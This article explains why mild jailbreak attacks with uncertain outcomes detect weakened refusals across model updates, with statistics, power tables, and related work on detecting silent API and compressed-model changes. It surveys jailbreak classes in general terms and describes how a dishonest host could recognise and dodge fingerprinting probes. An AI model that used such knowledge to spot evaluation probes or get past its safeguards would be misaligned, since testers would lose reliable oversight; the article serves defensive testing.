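# Why weak attacks can be the most informative probes of latent safety degradation

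## What it means for a model's safety to degrade unseen

Latent safety degradation is a weakening of a language model's refusals that does not yet show when people ask for harmful help in plain words. Developers often train models further, adapt them to new tasks and compress them to make them cheaper to run. Any of these changes can alter how firmly a model refuses, so developers repeat their safety tests on each new version. Weak attacks that succeed only some of the time may reveal this weakening better than the strongest attack available, because an attack that already succeeds almost every time has hardly any room to succeed more often when refusals weaken.

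### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. This stage doesn't teach it to refuse requests reliably, so developers add refusal training. In the simplest form, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model further on the pairs. Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and developers train it to give answers like the preferred ones. The aim is for the model to reject harmful requests while staying generally useful (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026).

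This training partly teaches the model to react to wording. Xue and colleagues found that models learn "refusal triggers", linguistic cues that accompanied refusals in the training data. Some of these cues are harmless, which is why trained models also refuse innocent questions. If refusal depends on wording, then rewording a harmful request can probably weaken the model's tendency to refuse it.

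In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models to refuse, using three different methods, and found that the training method changed how each model computed a refusal internally. No method achieved all three of their goals: refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and refusal that developers could correct with small edits. So two models may refuse the same requests even though one model's refusal is much easier to break than the other's.

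A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get around these safeguards and obtain output the model would normally refuse. This is roughly the definition in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests from an industry consortium. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes an example. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked a chatbot how to make a lethal mixture, and it declined. They then sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them the recipe.

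Companies also put other safeguards around a model, such as separate monitoring systems that block harmful output. Latent degradation is a weakening of the model's own refusals, and a good monitor could hide it from anyone who tests only the complete service.

### How testers arrive at an attack success rate

Testers usually report the outcome of such attacks as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks the procedure into parts. Testers start with a set of harmful requests. An attack transforms each request into a new prompt, and the target model responds to it. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether the response counts as harmful. Sending the request unchanged is an attack whose transformation does nothing, so plain requests also have a success rate.

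Strictly, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge marks as producing a harmful response. Many published figures instead count requests, and score a request as a success if any one of several attempts worked. The difference can be very large. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model, but the first was allowed 392 responses per request and the second only one. The score also depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one family of translation attacks at 96.0% with a judge that looked for refusal phrases and at 2.7% with a judge that checked for harmful content.

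### Attacks in order of effort

Attacks differ enormously in how much effort they take. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 published attacks against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and recorded the average number of tokens (short pieces of text) each used. The table orders the main classes of attack by effort and includes one of these measurements for each class where available.

| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Uses the model's responses? | Example cost in tokens, from Xu and colleagues |
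|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Sends the request unchanged | No | Not measured |
| Single rewording | Changes the wording or language once | No | About 1,800 |
| Fixed template | Puts every request into the same ready-made frame | No | About 900 |
| Iterative rewriting | Has a second model revise the prompt after each failure | Yes | About 74,000 |
| Tree, gradient or similar search | Generates many candidates and keeps the promising ones | Yes, sometimes with access to internals | About 444,000 |

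The low-effort classes of attack overlap in how much effort they take, and their order matters little. The more important distinction is between attacks that someone fixes in advance and attacks that adapt to the target. In iterative rewriting, an attacking model revises the prompt after each refusal and tries again. Tree search does this along several branches at a time. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a cycle in which one model proposes variants, another scores them, and the attack drops the poor branches. Gradient search needs a model whose internals the attacker can read, though *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) also covers methods that use random search to find additions to a prompt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues allowed their gradient attack 250 rounds of optimization, with 512 candidates in each.

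A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and repeating a plain request can make it a stronger attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model. Their content-reading judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because some of those responses were incoherent or off the point, and picking the worst of 100 gives a judge many chances to make a mistake.

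### A loss that plain requests do not reveal

Suppose a routine update turns version A of a model into version B. A tester sends both versions 100 harmful requests in plain words, and both refuse them all. The tester then runs a strong search that can try thousands of variants of each request, and it gets both versions to comply with all 100. A and B look identical on these two tests. Finally, the tester rewords every request in the same mild way, chosen in advance. A complies with 10 of the reworded requests, and B complies with 35.

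A and B differ in their safety margin, which is how much pressure a model's refusal of a request withstands before the model complies. Each request has its own margin. In both versions, every margin is large enough for the refusal to survive plain wording but too small for it to survive the search. The mild rewording applies pressure between these two, and it overcomes more of B's refusals than A's. B has therefore undergone latent safety degradation, meaning that it has lost margin but still refuses every plainly worded request. A response curve, which plots attack success against attack strength relative to margin, shows this more precisely.

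The loss matters even though B still passes the plain test. People often rephrase a refused request, and B will comply with more of these rephrasings. B also has less margin left if the next update weakens its safety a little further.

Developers can't see margins directly, but there is good evidence that they vary even when scores are similar. Maple and colleagues warn that two systems with similar scores on plain requests can differ substantially in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards. In their tests of eight open models, plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe responses only 1.56% of the time, the lowest rate of any category. Under attack, the rate rose to 16.67%, the largest rise of any category. Their automated judge makes frequent errors, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but a low rate on plain requests clearly did not guarantee a low rate under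 attack.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a case like the other half of the example. The Institute attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. It broke both, and the finished attacks worked about equally well. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours to break the other, which required a new attack. The systems had different safeguards and were not two versions of one model. But a tester who recorded only the final success rates would have missed a roughly fortyfold difference in effort.

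### Three questions that a test may answer

Testers run attacks for different reasons, and an attack that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

**Can anyone break the model, and at what cost?** A single successful attack is enough to show that a model can be broken, and Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of attacks an "existence proof". The UK AI Security Institute has found a jailbreak that works across a range of malicious requests for every system it has tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no such jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Answering questions like these requires the strongest attack the tester can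 afford.

How often ordinary misuse will succeed depends on what people ask and how hard they try, so the test requests and attacks have to resemble real ones in kind and proportion. Matching them is difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Developers can draw on their own traffic, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it tested GPT-6 Astra on requests from real use and from human attackers. But OpenAI describes these requests as challenging, so the model's failure rate on them does not measure its failure rate in everyday use.

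A regression test repeats the same measurements on each version of a model to check whether it has become worse than the last. The tester holds the requests, the attack, the settings and the judge fixed and changes only the model. The attack need not resemble anything a real attacker would do, and its success rate need not mean much on its own, as long as the rate changes when the safety margin changes.

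Developers already publish comparisons between versions. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and behaved much like Opus 4.8 in longer conversations. It also reported that another model, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models. Similar refusal rates are consistent with no loss of safety, but the tester also saw them when sending plain requests to versions A and B. Besides measuring refusals, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads.

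The argument for weak attacks applies only to the regression question. The argument is that a tester looking for a small loss of margin learns most from attacks whose outcome on the old version is uncertain. If a model refuses plain requests but a determined search can break it, those will often be low-effort attacks such as a fixed rewording. The argument does not imply that a model that resists mild rewordings is secure, or that the success rate of a mild rewording predicts how much misuse will occur.

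A strong search can still be informative if the tester measures how long it takes instead of whether it succeeds, as the Institute's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours shows. But repeating such a search for every update would take a lot of expert time, and how long an expert needs also depends on luck and on which weaknesses happen to be public. The case for weak attacks is strongest where testers compare success rates and have to do so often.

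### Weak in relation to which model?

An attack's chance of success depends on the model as well as the attack, so an attack that takes more effort can succeed less often. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the attack that took the most effort, a search, succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on six models from 2023 to 2025, but only 0% to 5% of the time on the other four. On those four, the attack that took the least effort, a fixed template, succeeded 28% to 69.5% of the time. A tester tracking one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have found the search nearly useless for detecting a small loss of safety, and the template, which succeeded 40% of the time, far more responsive.

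Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used tree search against two of Anthropic's newer models and broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of harmful aims and Fable 5 on 6.1%. A single mild rewording might almost never work against models this resistant, so the useful probe for them may be an attack that would count as strong against most others.

An attack can therefore be too weak to reveal a difference between versions. If the tester in the example had chosen a still gentler rewording that both A and B refused every time, the loss would have stayed hidden, as it did with the plain requests. A low success rate can also have causes other than refusal. Maple and colleagues found that attacks which disguise a request in an encoding succeeded less often than role-play, and they suggest that some models could not decode the request. If a later version learns to read the encoding,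 the attack may start to work even though the model's willingness to refuse has not changed.

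## How a small loss of margin changes attack success

Versions A and B in the earlier example looked identical under plain requests and under a strong search, and differed only under a mild rewording. A short calculation explains why, and testers can use it to find how many attempts they need to detect a given loss of margin.

### The response curve

Let s be the strength of an attack and m the safety margin of the request, both on the same scale. When s is far below m, the model almost always refuses. When s is far above m, it almost always complies, and when the two are equal, refusal and compliance are equally likely. The logistic curve is a simple formula that behaves this way:

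p = σ(a(s − m)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, and the steepness a sets how quickly p rises as the attack's strength passes the margin. The curve is S-shaped, flat at the bottom and the top.

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(a(s − m)), so a given loss of margin multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the initial success rate. With a = 1, a loss of 0.5 multiplies them by about 1.65. Margin has no natural unit, so "a loss of 0.5" means only that the odds increase by this factor.

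The curve comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams. *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) uses it to relate an examinee's ability to the chance of answering a question of known difficulty correctly. For a language model, refusing corresponds to a correct answer, margin to ability, and attack strength to difficulty. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fits the same curve to safety benchmarks.

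There is some evidence that jailbreaks follow a curve of this shape. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair trying to talk the other into complying. For most targets, success followed an S-shaped curve as the attacker's general ability rose relative to the target's. Four early Llama models were exceptions and resisted far better than their ability predicted. These results support the logistic curve only indirectly, because the gap in ability is a proxy for attack strength minus margin, and attackers had up to 25 attempts at each request.

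### How much one attempt reveals

When margin shrinks slightly, p rises. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of the curve with respect to margin is

dp/dm = −a·p(1 − p)

The size of this slope is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals a/4, and it falls toward zero at both ends.

The noise also shrinks at both ends. A success rate near zero barely fluctuates, so one might hope to notice even a tiny rise in it. Unfortunately, the signal shrinks faster than the noise. The slope is proportional to p(1 − p), while the standard deviation of a single attempt is only proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). Fisher information combines the two by dividing the squared slope by the variance:

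I = [a·p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a²·p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity to pick the most informative test questions for a language model. Information adds up over independent attempts, so the standard error of the estimated margin after n attempts is about 1/√(nI). With a = 1 and p = 0.5, 100 attempts give a standard error of 0.2. The same precision takes about 1,300 attempts at p = 2% and about 25,000 at p = 0.1%.

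Percentage points can make a test look more precise near the ceiling than it is, because a point there represents more margin than a point in the middle. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how often models decline options that would expand their own resources or role. When a model gave the safe answer about 95% of the time, 30 sets of questions were enough to reliably detect a fall of about 3 points. For models that gave it about 85% or 63% of the time, the same test could detect only falls of about 6.5 to 11 points. The test was no more precise near the ceiling in log-odds, the scale on which margin moves evenly, since a fall from 95% to 92% is a shift of 0.50 and a fall from 63% to 52% is a shift of 0.45.

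### A loss of 0.5 from four starting points

Suppose an update removes 0.5 of margin and the steepness is 1. The tester wants a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly reports a change in 5% of comparisons between identical versions. The tester also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the update, the number of independent attempts needed on each version is approximately

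n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Rise in points | Information per attempt, before | Attempts needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.06 | 0.001 | about 50,000 |
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 | 0.020 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 | 0.250 | about 250 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 | 0.020 | about 4,100 |

The loss of margin is the same in every row. A tester who makes 300 attempts per version has about an 86% chance of detecting this loss with the probe that starts at 50%, compared with about 16% for the probe at 2% and 11% for the probe at 98%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this sort of power analysis for deciding whether an evaluation can test a given hypothesis. A tester who cares only about losses can use a one-sided test, which cuts the 250 attempts to about 200.

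The table shows that very weak attacks are poor probes, as are very strong ones. A plain request that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is a worse probe than a search that succeeds 98% of the time. The best probe is an attack whose outcome is uncertain, which for A and B is the mild rewording and for a more resistant model may be the search.

The comparison also assumes that all the probes are equally steep, and strong attacks may be steeper. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attacks shifted the success curve and made it steeper, but they measured steepness in relation to ability, not margin, so it isn't clear how far the finding applies here. Information grows with the square of the steepness a, so an attack twice as steep gives as much information per attempt at a 93% success rate as the gentler attack does at 50%. At 98% it would give only about a third as much. If strong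 attacks are also steeper in margin, the best probe would be a strong attack held back until it succeeds about half the time. Its difficulty would have to be set carefully, because, as Chang and Ying point out, a very steep test item gives almost no information unless its difficulty closely matches the examinee's ability.

### Why the best starting point is below 50%

Fisher information describes an extremely small change, whereas a real loss moves the success rate from one point on the curve to another. The test works best when both points are in the steep middle of the curve, ideally at equal distances on either side of 50% on the log-odds scale. For a loss of 0.5, the best starting rate is 44%, which rises to 56%. This takes about 250 attempts, only slightly fewer than the 254 needed when starting at 50%.

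The starting success rate matters more for larger losses. The best attack for detecting a loss of 2 starts at about 27% and needs roughly 15 attempts per version, compared with 19 for an attack that starts at 50%, though the approximation is crude for such small numbers. For a loss of 5, the best starting rate is about 8%. The same asymmetry explains why the probe at 2% needs fewer attempts than the probe at 98%. A loss of margin moves the first toward the middle of the curve and the second closer to 100%.

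Testers rarely know how large a loss to expect, but the peak is broad. Any success rate between 30% and 70% gives at least 84% of the maximum information, and a tester looking for losses should prefer the lower half of that range.

### Near-zero probes as alarms

A probe that almost never succeeds can still be useful for catching a large loss of margin. Suppose its success rate is 0.1% and an update removes 5 units of margin, which multiplies the odds of success by about 148 and raises the success rate to 13%. In 12 attempts, the tester then has an 81% chance of seeing at least one success, compared with about 1% before the update. A single success is therefore good reason to investigate. After a loss of 0.5 units, however, the same 12 attempts would produce a success only 2% of the time.

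A probe that starts at 50% would also catch the large loss, but it couldn't show how large the loss was. Its success rate would rise to 99.3% after a loss of 5 and to 99.97% after a loss of 8. The near-zero probe's success rate would rise to 13% and 75%, so the two losses would be easy to tell apart.

When a weak attack used as an alarm fails, the failure is little evidence that the model's safety is intact. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) makes a similar point about tests built from a few extremely hard problems. One success is very informative, but failure is the expected result and so is not. If 12 attempts produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

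Alarms are also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, 12 attempts on an unchanged model will set off the alarm about 11% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula: an event with probability p per attempt happens at least once in K independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. This applies to false positives as well as to real successes, so a 1% error rate produces at least one false positive in 90 attempts about 60% of the time. A person can catch these errors by reading all the flagged responses, because an alarm produces only a few.

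Without such checks, a judge's false positives make small losses even harder to detect near the floor. They raise the floor above zero, as examinees' correct guesses do in a version of the curve that Chang and Ying describe. With a false-positive rate of 1%, detecting a margin loss of 0.5 when the true success rate starts at 0.1% would take more than 400,000 attempts per version instead of about 50,000.

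Retrying a probe that almost never succeeds is an inefficient way to make it more informative. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 69 attempts will produce at least one success about half the time. The resulting score of 50% per request looks ideal, but each result requires 69 responses. Per response, the retried probe gives about 36 times less information than a probe that succeeds half the time on a single attempt.

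### What a 50% average can hide

So far each probe has had one success rate, but real tests average over many prompts, and the average can mislead. If half the prompts in a set succeed 99.9% of the time and the other half 0.1%, the average is 50%, but a margin loss of 0.5 raises it only to 50.05%. If every prompt had started at 50%, the same loss would have raised the average to 62%.

The information in a set of prompts depends on the average of p(1 − p), where p is the attack's success rate on each prompt. This average equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance of p across prompts, where p̄ is the overall success rate. For a given overall success rate, a loss of margin is therefore less visible when success rates vary more between prompts.

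Requests seem to differ a lot in how often an attack succeeds on them. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They report that common attacks often give an α below 1 and a β below 2. An α below 1 means that many requests have success rates near zero. If β is also below 1, many others have rates near 100%. With both parameters at 0.5, the average success rate is 50%, but the average information is half of what prompts at exactly 50% would give. With both at 0.1, the average information is one sixth of that amount.

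*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful requests, with no attack applied, on four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). On Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the requests got the same kind of response all 20 times, usually a refusal. Only 14% were substantially unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed. A mild attack would probably make the outcome uncertain for more requests. Twenty responses also can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a low one, since a request that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all 20 times.

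The uncertain prompts were also unevenly spread across types of harm. About 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. If testers keep every prompt near 50%, their test may mostly measure how the model handles copyright requests, so they need to look for uncertain prompts within each type of harm.

Resampling finds such prompts only when the model's output is random. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely next word, so in principle each prompt either always succeeds or always fails. (In practice, 5% to 12% of prompts in Larsen's study still changed at temperature zero, because of small numerical differences between runs and errors by the judge.) The response curve for a single prompt then becomes a step, and an update turns a refusal into a success only if it lowers the prompt's margin below the attack's strength. The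 informative prompts are the near misses, whose margin was only slightly above the attack's strength, and repeating a prompt doesn't identify them. Suppose the rewording example used deterministic output, and B complied with the same 10 requests as A plus 25 more. Those 25 would be the near misses, and the other 75 would give the same result on both versions.

### Comparing the same prompts on both versions

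Since prompts differ so much, a tester should run the same ones on both versions and compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose A complies with 40 of 100 prompts and B with 48. If each version had received its own random sample of prompts, B would comply with at least 8 more than A by chance about 13% of the time. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise when both versions receive the same prompts.

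| | Only A complies | Only B complies | Same result on both | Chance of so lopsided a split if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly stable prompts | 2 | 10 | 88 | 1.9% |
| Mostly unstable prompts | 22 | 30 | 48 | 17% |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose results differed between the two versions. If the update made no difference to the success rate, each of these prompts is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like a fair coin toss. Getting 10 or more heads in 12 tosses is unusual, but getting 30 or more in 52 is not.

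*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has reduced its accuracy. The adapted test is one-sided because the aim is to detect only degradation. In a typical case, with accuracy around 50% and about 10% of answers changing, treating the two sets of results as independent overstates the uncertainty about 2.2-fold, and a tester would need about five times as many questions to compensate. With some 20,000 questions, the paired test detected a fall of 0.3 points.

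The evidence of degradation is that more answers change for the worse than for the better. Changed answers alone are not evidence of harm, because Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% to 2.8% of results changed when they reran an identical model or altered only the hardware or software that ran it.

They also show that prompts whose results never change make a test longer without adding signal. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 exam questions with some randomness, and 5,604 questions gave the same result every time. Dropping those questions cut the test almost in half but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 changes that appeared in one compressed version of the model. These tests measured accuracy, but the same statistics apply to refusals.

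Pairing removes the noise from differences between prompts but not the randomness in the model's own responses, so it helps very little if every prompt has a success rate of exactly 50%. It reduces the number of attempts needed with a mixed set of prompts, but a set of uncertain prompts still needs fewer. In the Beta example with both parameters at 0.5, a tester who pairs the results needs about twice as many attempts as with uniform prompts at 50%, and a tester who draws a new random sample of prompts for each version needs about four times as many.

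Several attempts per prompt reduce the remaining randomness. Wang illustrates the combined effect with a coding test of 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging makes the result more precise for the prompts in the set, but a tester who wants to draw conclusions about other requests also needs enough different prompts. Paraphrases of one request don't count as different prompts, which is why Kaplan treats each group of six paraphrases as a single unit.

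### What the calculation assumes

The calculation uses the same margin for every attack on a given request. If different attacks depend on different margins, a probe can entirely miss a loss in a margin it doesn't test, no matter how uncertain the probe's outcome is.

It also assumes that steepness stays the same. Suppose an update leaves every margin unchanged but lowers the steepness from 1 to 0.8, perhaps because the model's responses have become more random. A probe with a 50% success rate stays at 50%. A probe at 2% rises to 4.3%, which looks like a loss of margin, and a probe at 98% falls to 96%, which looks like a gain. A tester who runs probes at several success rates can distinguish this from a real loss of margin, which would raise all three.

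The third assumption is that the update lowers every margin by the same amount. Kaplan provides a counterexample. The study fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. When the models answered without reasoning first, the one trained on harmful advice gave safe answers to the questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often. When they reasoned first, the difference was about 1 point, which is within the noise.

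The ceiling explains only part of this. With reasoning on, the comparison model gave the safe answer 97% of the time, so a small shift would have been harder to see. But without reasoning, the rate fell from about 85% to 55%, a shift of about 1.5 in log-odds. The same shift from 97% would have lowered the rate to about 86%, which the test would easily have detected. The same fine-tuning therefore caused a much smaller shift with reasoning on, and even a well-chosen probe in that setting could have missed a change that was obvious with reasoning off. Testers should keep the reasoning setting fixed when they compare versions, and repeat the comparison for each setting people will use.

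## Inputs near a decision boundary as detectors of model change

The calculation above predicts that a test input reveals most about a change when its outcome was uncertain beforehand. The most direct test comes from outside AI safety. Companies that offer language models through an API can change them without telling their customers, who see only the replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting such changes. The paper cites as one motivation the 2025 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure, which went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

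### Border inputs

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature controls how the scores turn into probabilities. Suppose two tokens lead and the gap between their scores is g. At temperature τ, the model picks the leading token with probability p = σ(g/τ). This is the same logistic curve as before, with g replacing attack strength minus margin and 1/τ replacing the steepness. A border input is one where g is zero, or so small that the model's first token varies between runs even at the lowest temperature.

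Chauvin and colleagues consider a very small change to the model's parameters and ask how well the best possible test could detect it from a fixed number of samples. The answer depends on a single quantity, the squared signal-to-noise ratio. It compares how far the change shifts the output probabilities with how much the sampled tokens vary anyway. With two tokens, their general formula reduces to

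SNR² = d²·p(1 − p)/τ²

where d is the rate at which the change moves the gap. This is the Fisher information from the previous section in another setting.

Lowering the temperature makes the ratio larger through the division by τ². But if one token leads, it also shrinks p(1 − p) roughly like e^(−g/τ), which falls faster than 1/τ² grows. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token leads and grows without limit if two or more tie, unless the change moves all the tied scores equally. With d = 1 and a temperature of 1, a tie gives a squared ratio of 0.25 and a gap of 1 gives 0.20, so the two inputs are almost equally useful. At temperature 0.1, the tie gives 25 and the gap of 1 gives 0.0045.

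Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, which in theory should almost never happen. They attribute the ties to rounding in computer arithmetic and to small variations between runs.

### Finding and using them

The search for border inputs needs no access to the model's internals. Chauvin and colleagues send many very short prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keep those whose first output token varies. Three tries catch 75% of border inputs with two equally likely first tokens, and cost slightly less per border input found than two tries would. On nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the search kept between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts (roughly 0.5% to 6%).

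They then record 50 replies to each chosen prompt as a reference. To check for a change later, they send five border inputs three times each and measure how far the new mix of tokens is from the reference. One input wouldn't be enough, because three samples from an unchanged model split evenly between two tokens all agree a quarter of the time, which looks as if the model had changed to favor one token. In their tests, sampling five prompts ten times each also worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

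The controlled tests used known changes to the nine models: fine-tuning them, deleting some of their parameters or adding random noise. Each detection method's score is the chance that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. Border inputs scored 0.90, at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best other method that also used only the model's text scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, hence the 30-fold saving. Border inputs still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

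A detector with a score of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms.

Evidence from live endpoints is more limited. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's copy of one model), but only to measure how common border inputs are. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts each, and on 78% with 2,000 prompts and extra effort on reasoning models. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days, counting only shifts that lasted at least four days, and flagged eight shifts. One matched a public notice that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model, and two more may relate to a similar notice. It is unknown whether the other five were real or how many changes the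 method missed.

The method also has practical limits. It checks only one token, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. One of the nine open models began every reply with the same token, so the test had to use the second. Border inputs also don't carry over between models. A border input for one model was barely more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model (odds ratio 1.07), while the odds ratio for another provider's copy of the same model was 2.4.

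Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, object that testers may therefore have to search for new border inputs after every change. Their alternative uses the same prompts for every model, but needs 800 short requests per check instead of 15. It detected a new model version and a compressed model at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

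Studies of compressed models independently support the boundary principle. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it is cheaper to run. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions contained between 86% and 100% of the answers that quantization changed, depending on the type of quantization, which confirmed a preregistered prediction. Even at 86%, the answer to one of these questions was about 30 times as likely to change as the answer to a question where the model was more confident. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation more generally, that the number of decisions that change depends on how many were close to the boundary.

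### Sensitive samples and boundary methods compared

Researchers were choosing inputs for their sensitivity well before this. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, considered a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud service and later wants to check that nobody has altered it. Their method, sensitive-sample fingerprinting, starts from an ordinary image x and adjusts it slightly to maximize

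S = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

where f is the model's output and W its parameters. A large S means that even a small change in the parameters moves the output. He and colleagues reported that this detected more than 99% of attacks with fewer than ten queries.

They also noticed that a single image can fail to reveal some changes. If a neuron is inactive on that image, altering the weights that carry its signal forward doesn't affect the output. They therefore chose sets of images that together activated as many neurons as possible. Safety probes likewise don't detect losses in margins they don't test.

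A large S doesn't guarantee that an image is near a decision boundary. Its output probabilities may change while the top label stays the same, and many services return only the label. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) compared five methods using only labels. They made 30 modified models for each combination of three image-classifier designs and three datasets, 270 in all. The modifications included fine-tuning, hidden backdoors, quantization and the deletion of small weights. The table shows how often each method's images changed label.

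| Method | How it chooses images | Labels changed | Advantage over ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | Near steep boundaries between several classes | 49.4% | 0.42 |
| IBSF | Near points where several classes meet | 45.8% | 0.39 |
| PublicCheck | Near a boundary, using a generative model | 29.4% | 0.22 |
| MiSentry | By disagreement with a set of modified models | 20.8% | 0.14 |
| Sensitive samples | By response to changes in the final layer's weights | 13.0% | 0.06 |
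| Ordinary images | No selection | 7.1% | – |

The three methods that target boundaries did best on average, as the principle predicts. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being near a boundary. Results also varied widely by type of modification. Sensitive samples changed label much more often than ordinary images under backdoors and targeted attacks, but slightly less often under the other four types. SDBF's advantage ranged from 18 percentage points under targeted attacks to 73 under backdoors.

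### Sensitive probes are easier to recognize

Hoque and colleagues also prove that this advantage has a cost. For each input, consider the probability that a randomly chosen modification changes its label. If probes and ordinary inputs came from the same distribution, the average of this probability would be the same for both. Any gap Δ between the averages therefore shows that the distributions differ, by at least |Δ| in total variation distance (a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap). It follows that someone can tell probes from ordinary inputs with a balanced accuracy of at least

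(1 + |Δ|)/2

A dishonest host can try to detect probes by running each query through both the original model and a modified one, and treating the query as a probe if the labels differ. Against SDBF, this would correctly identify 49.4% of the probes and 92.9% of the ordinary images, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 71.1%.

In practice, the probes were far easier to recognize than this minimum implies. When the host knew which method the customer was using, detectors that needed only one run of the model caught between 96.1% and 100% of the probes. Sensitivity explains only part of this. For sensitive samples, the theorem guarantees a balanced accuracy of 52.9%, yet the detector caught 99.8% of them. Hoque and colleagues attribute much of the difference to artifacts that each method leaves in the images it generates.

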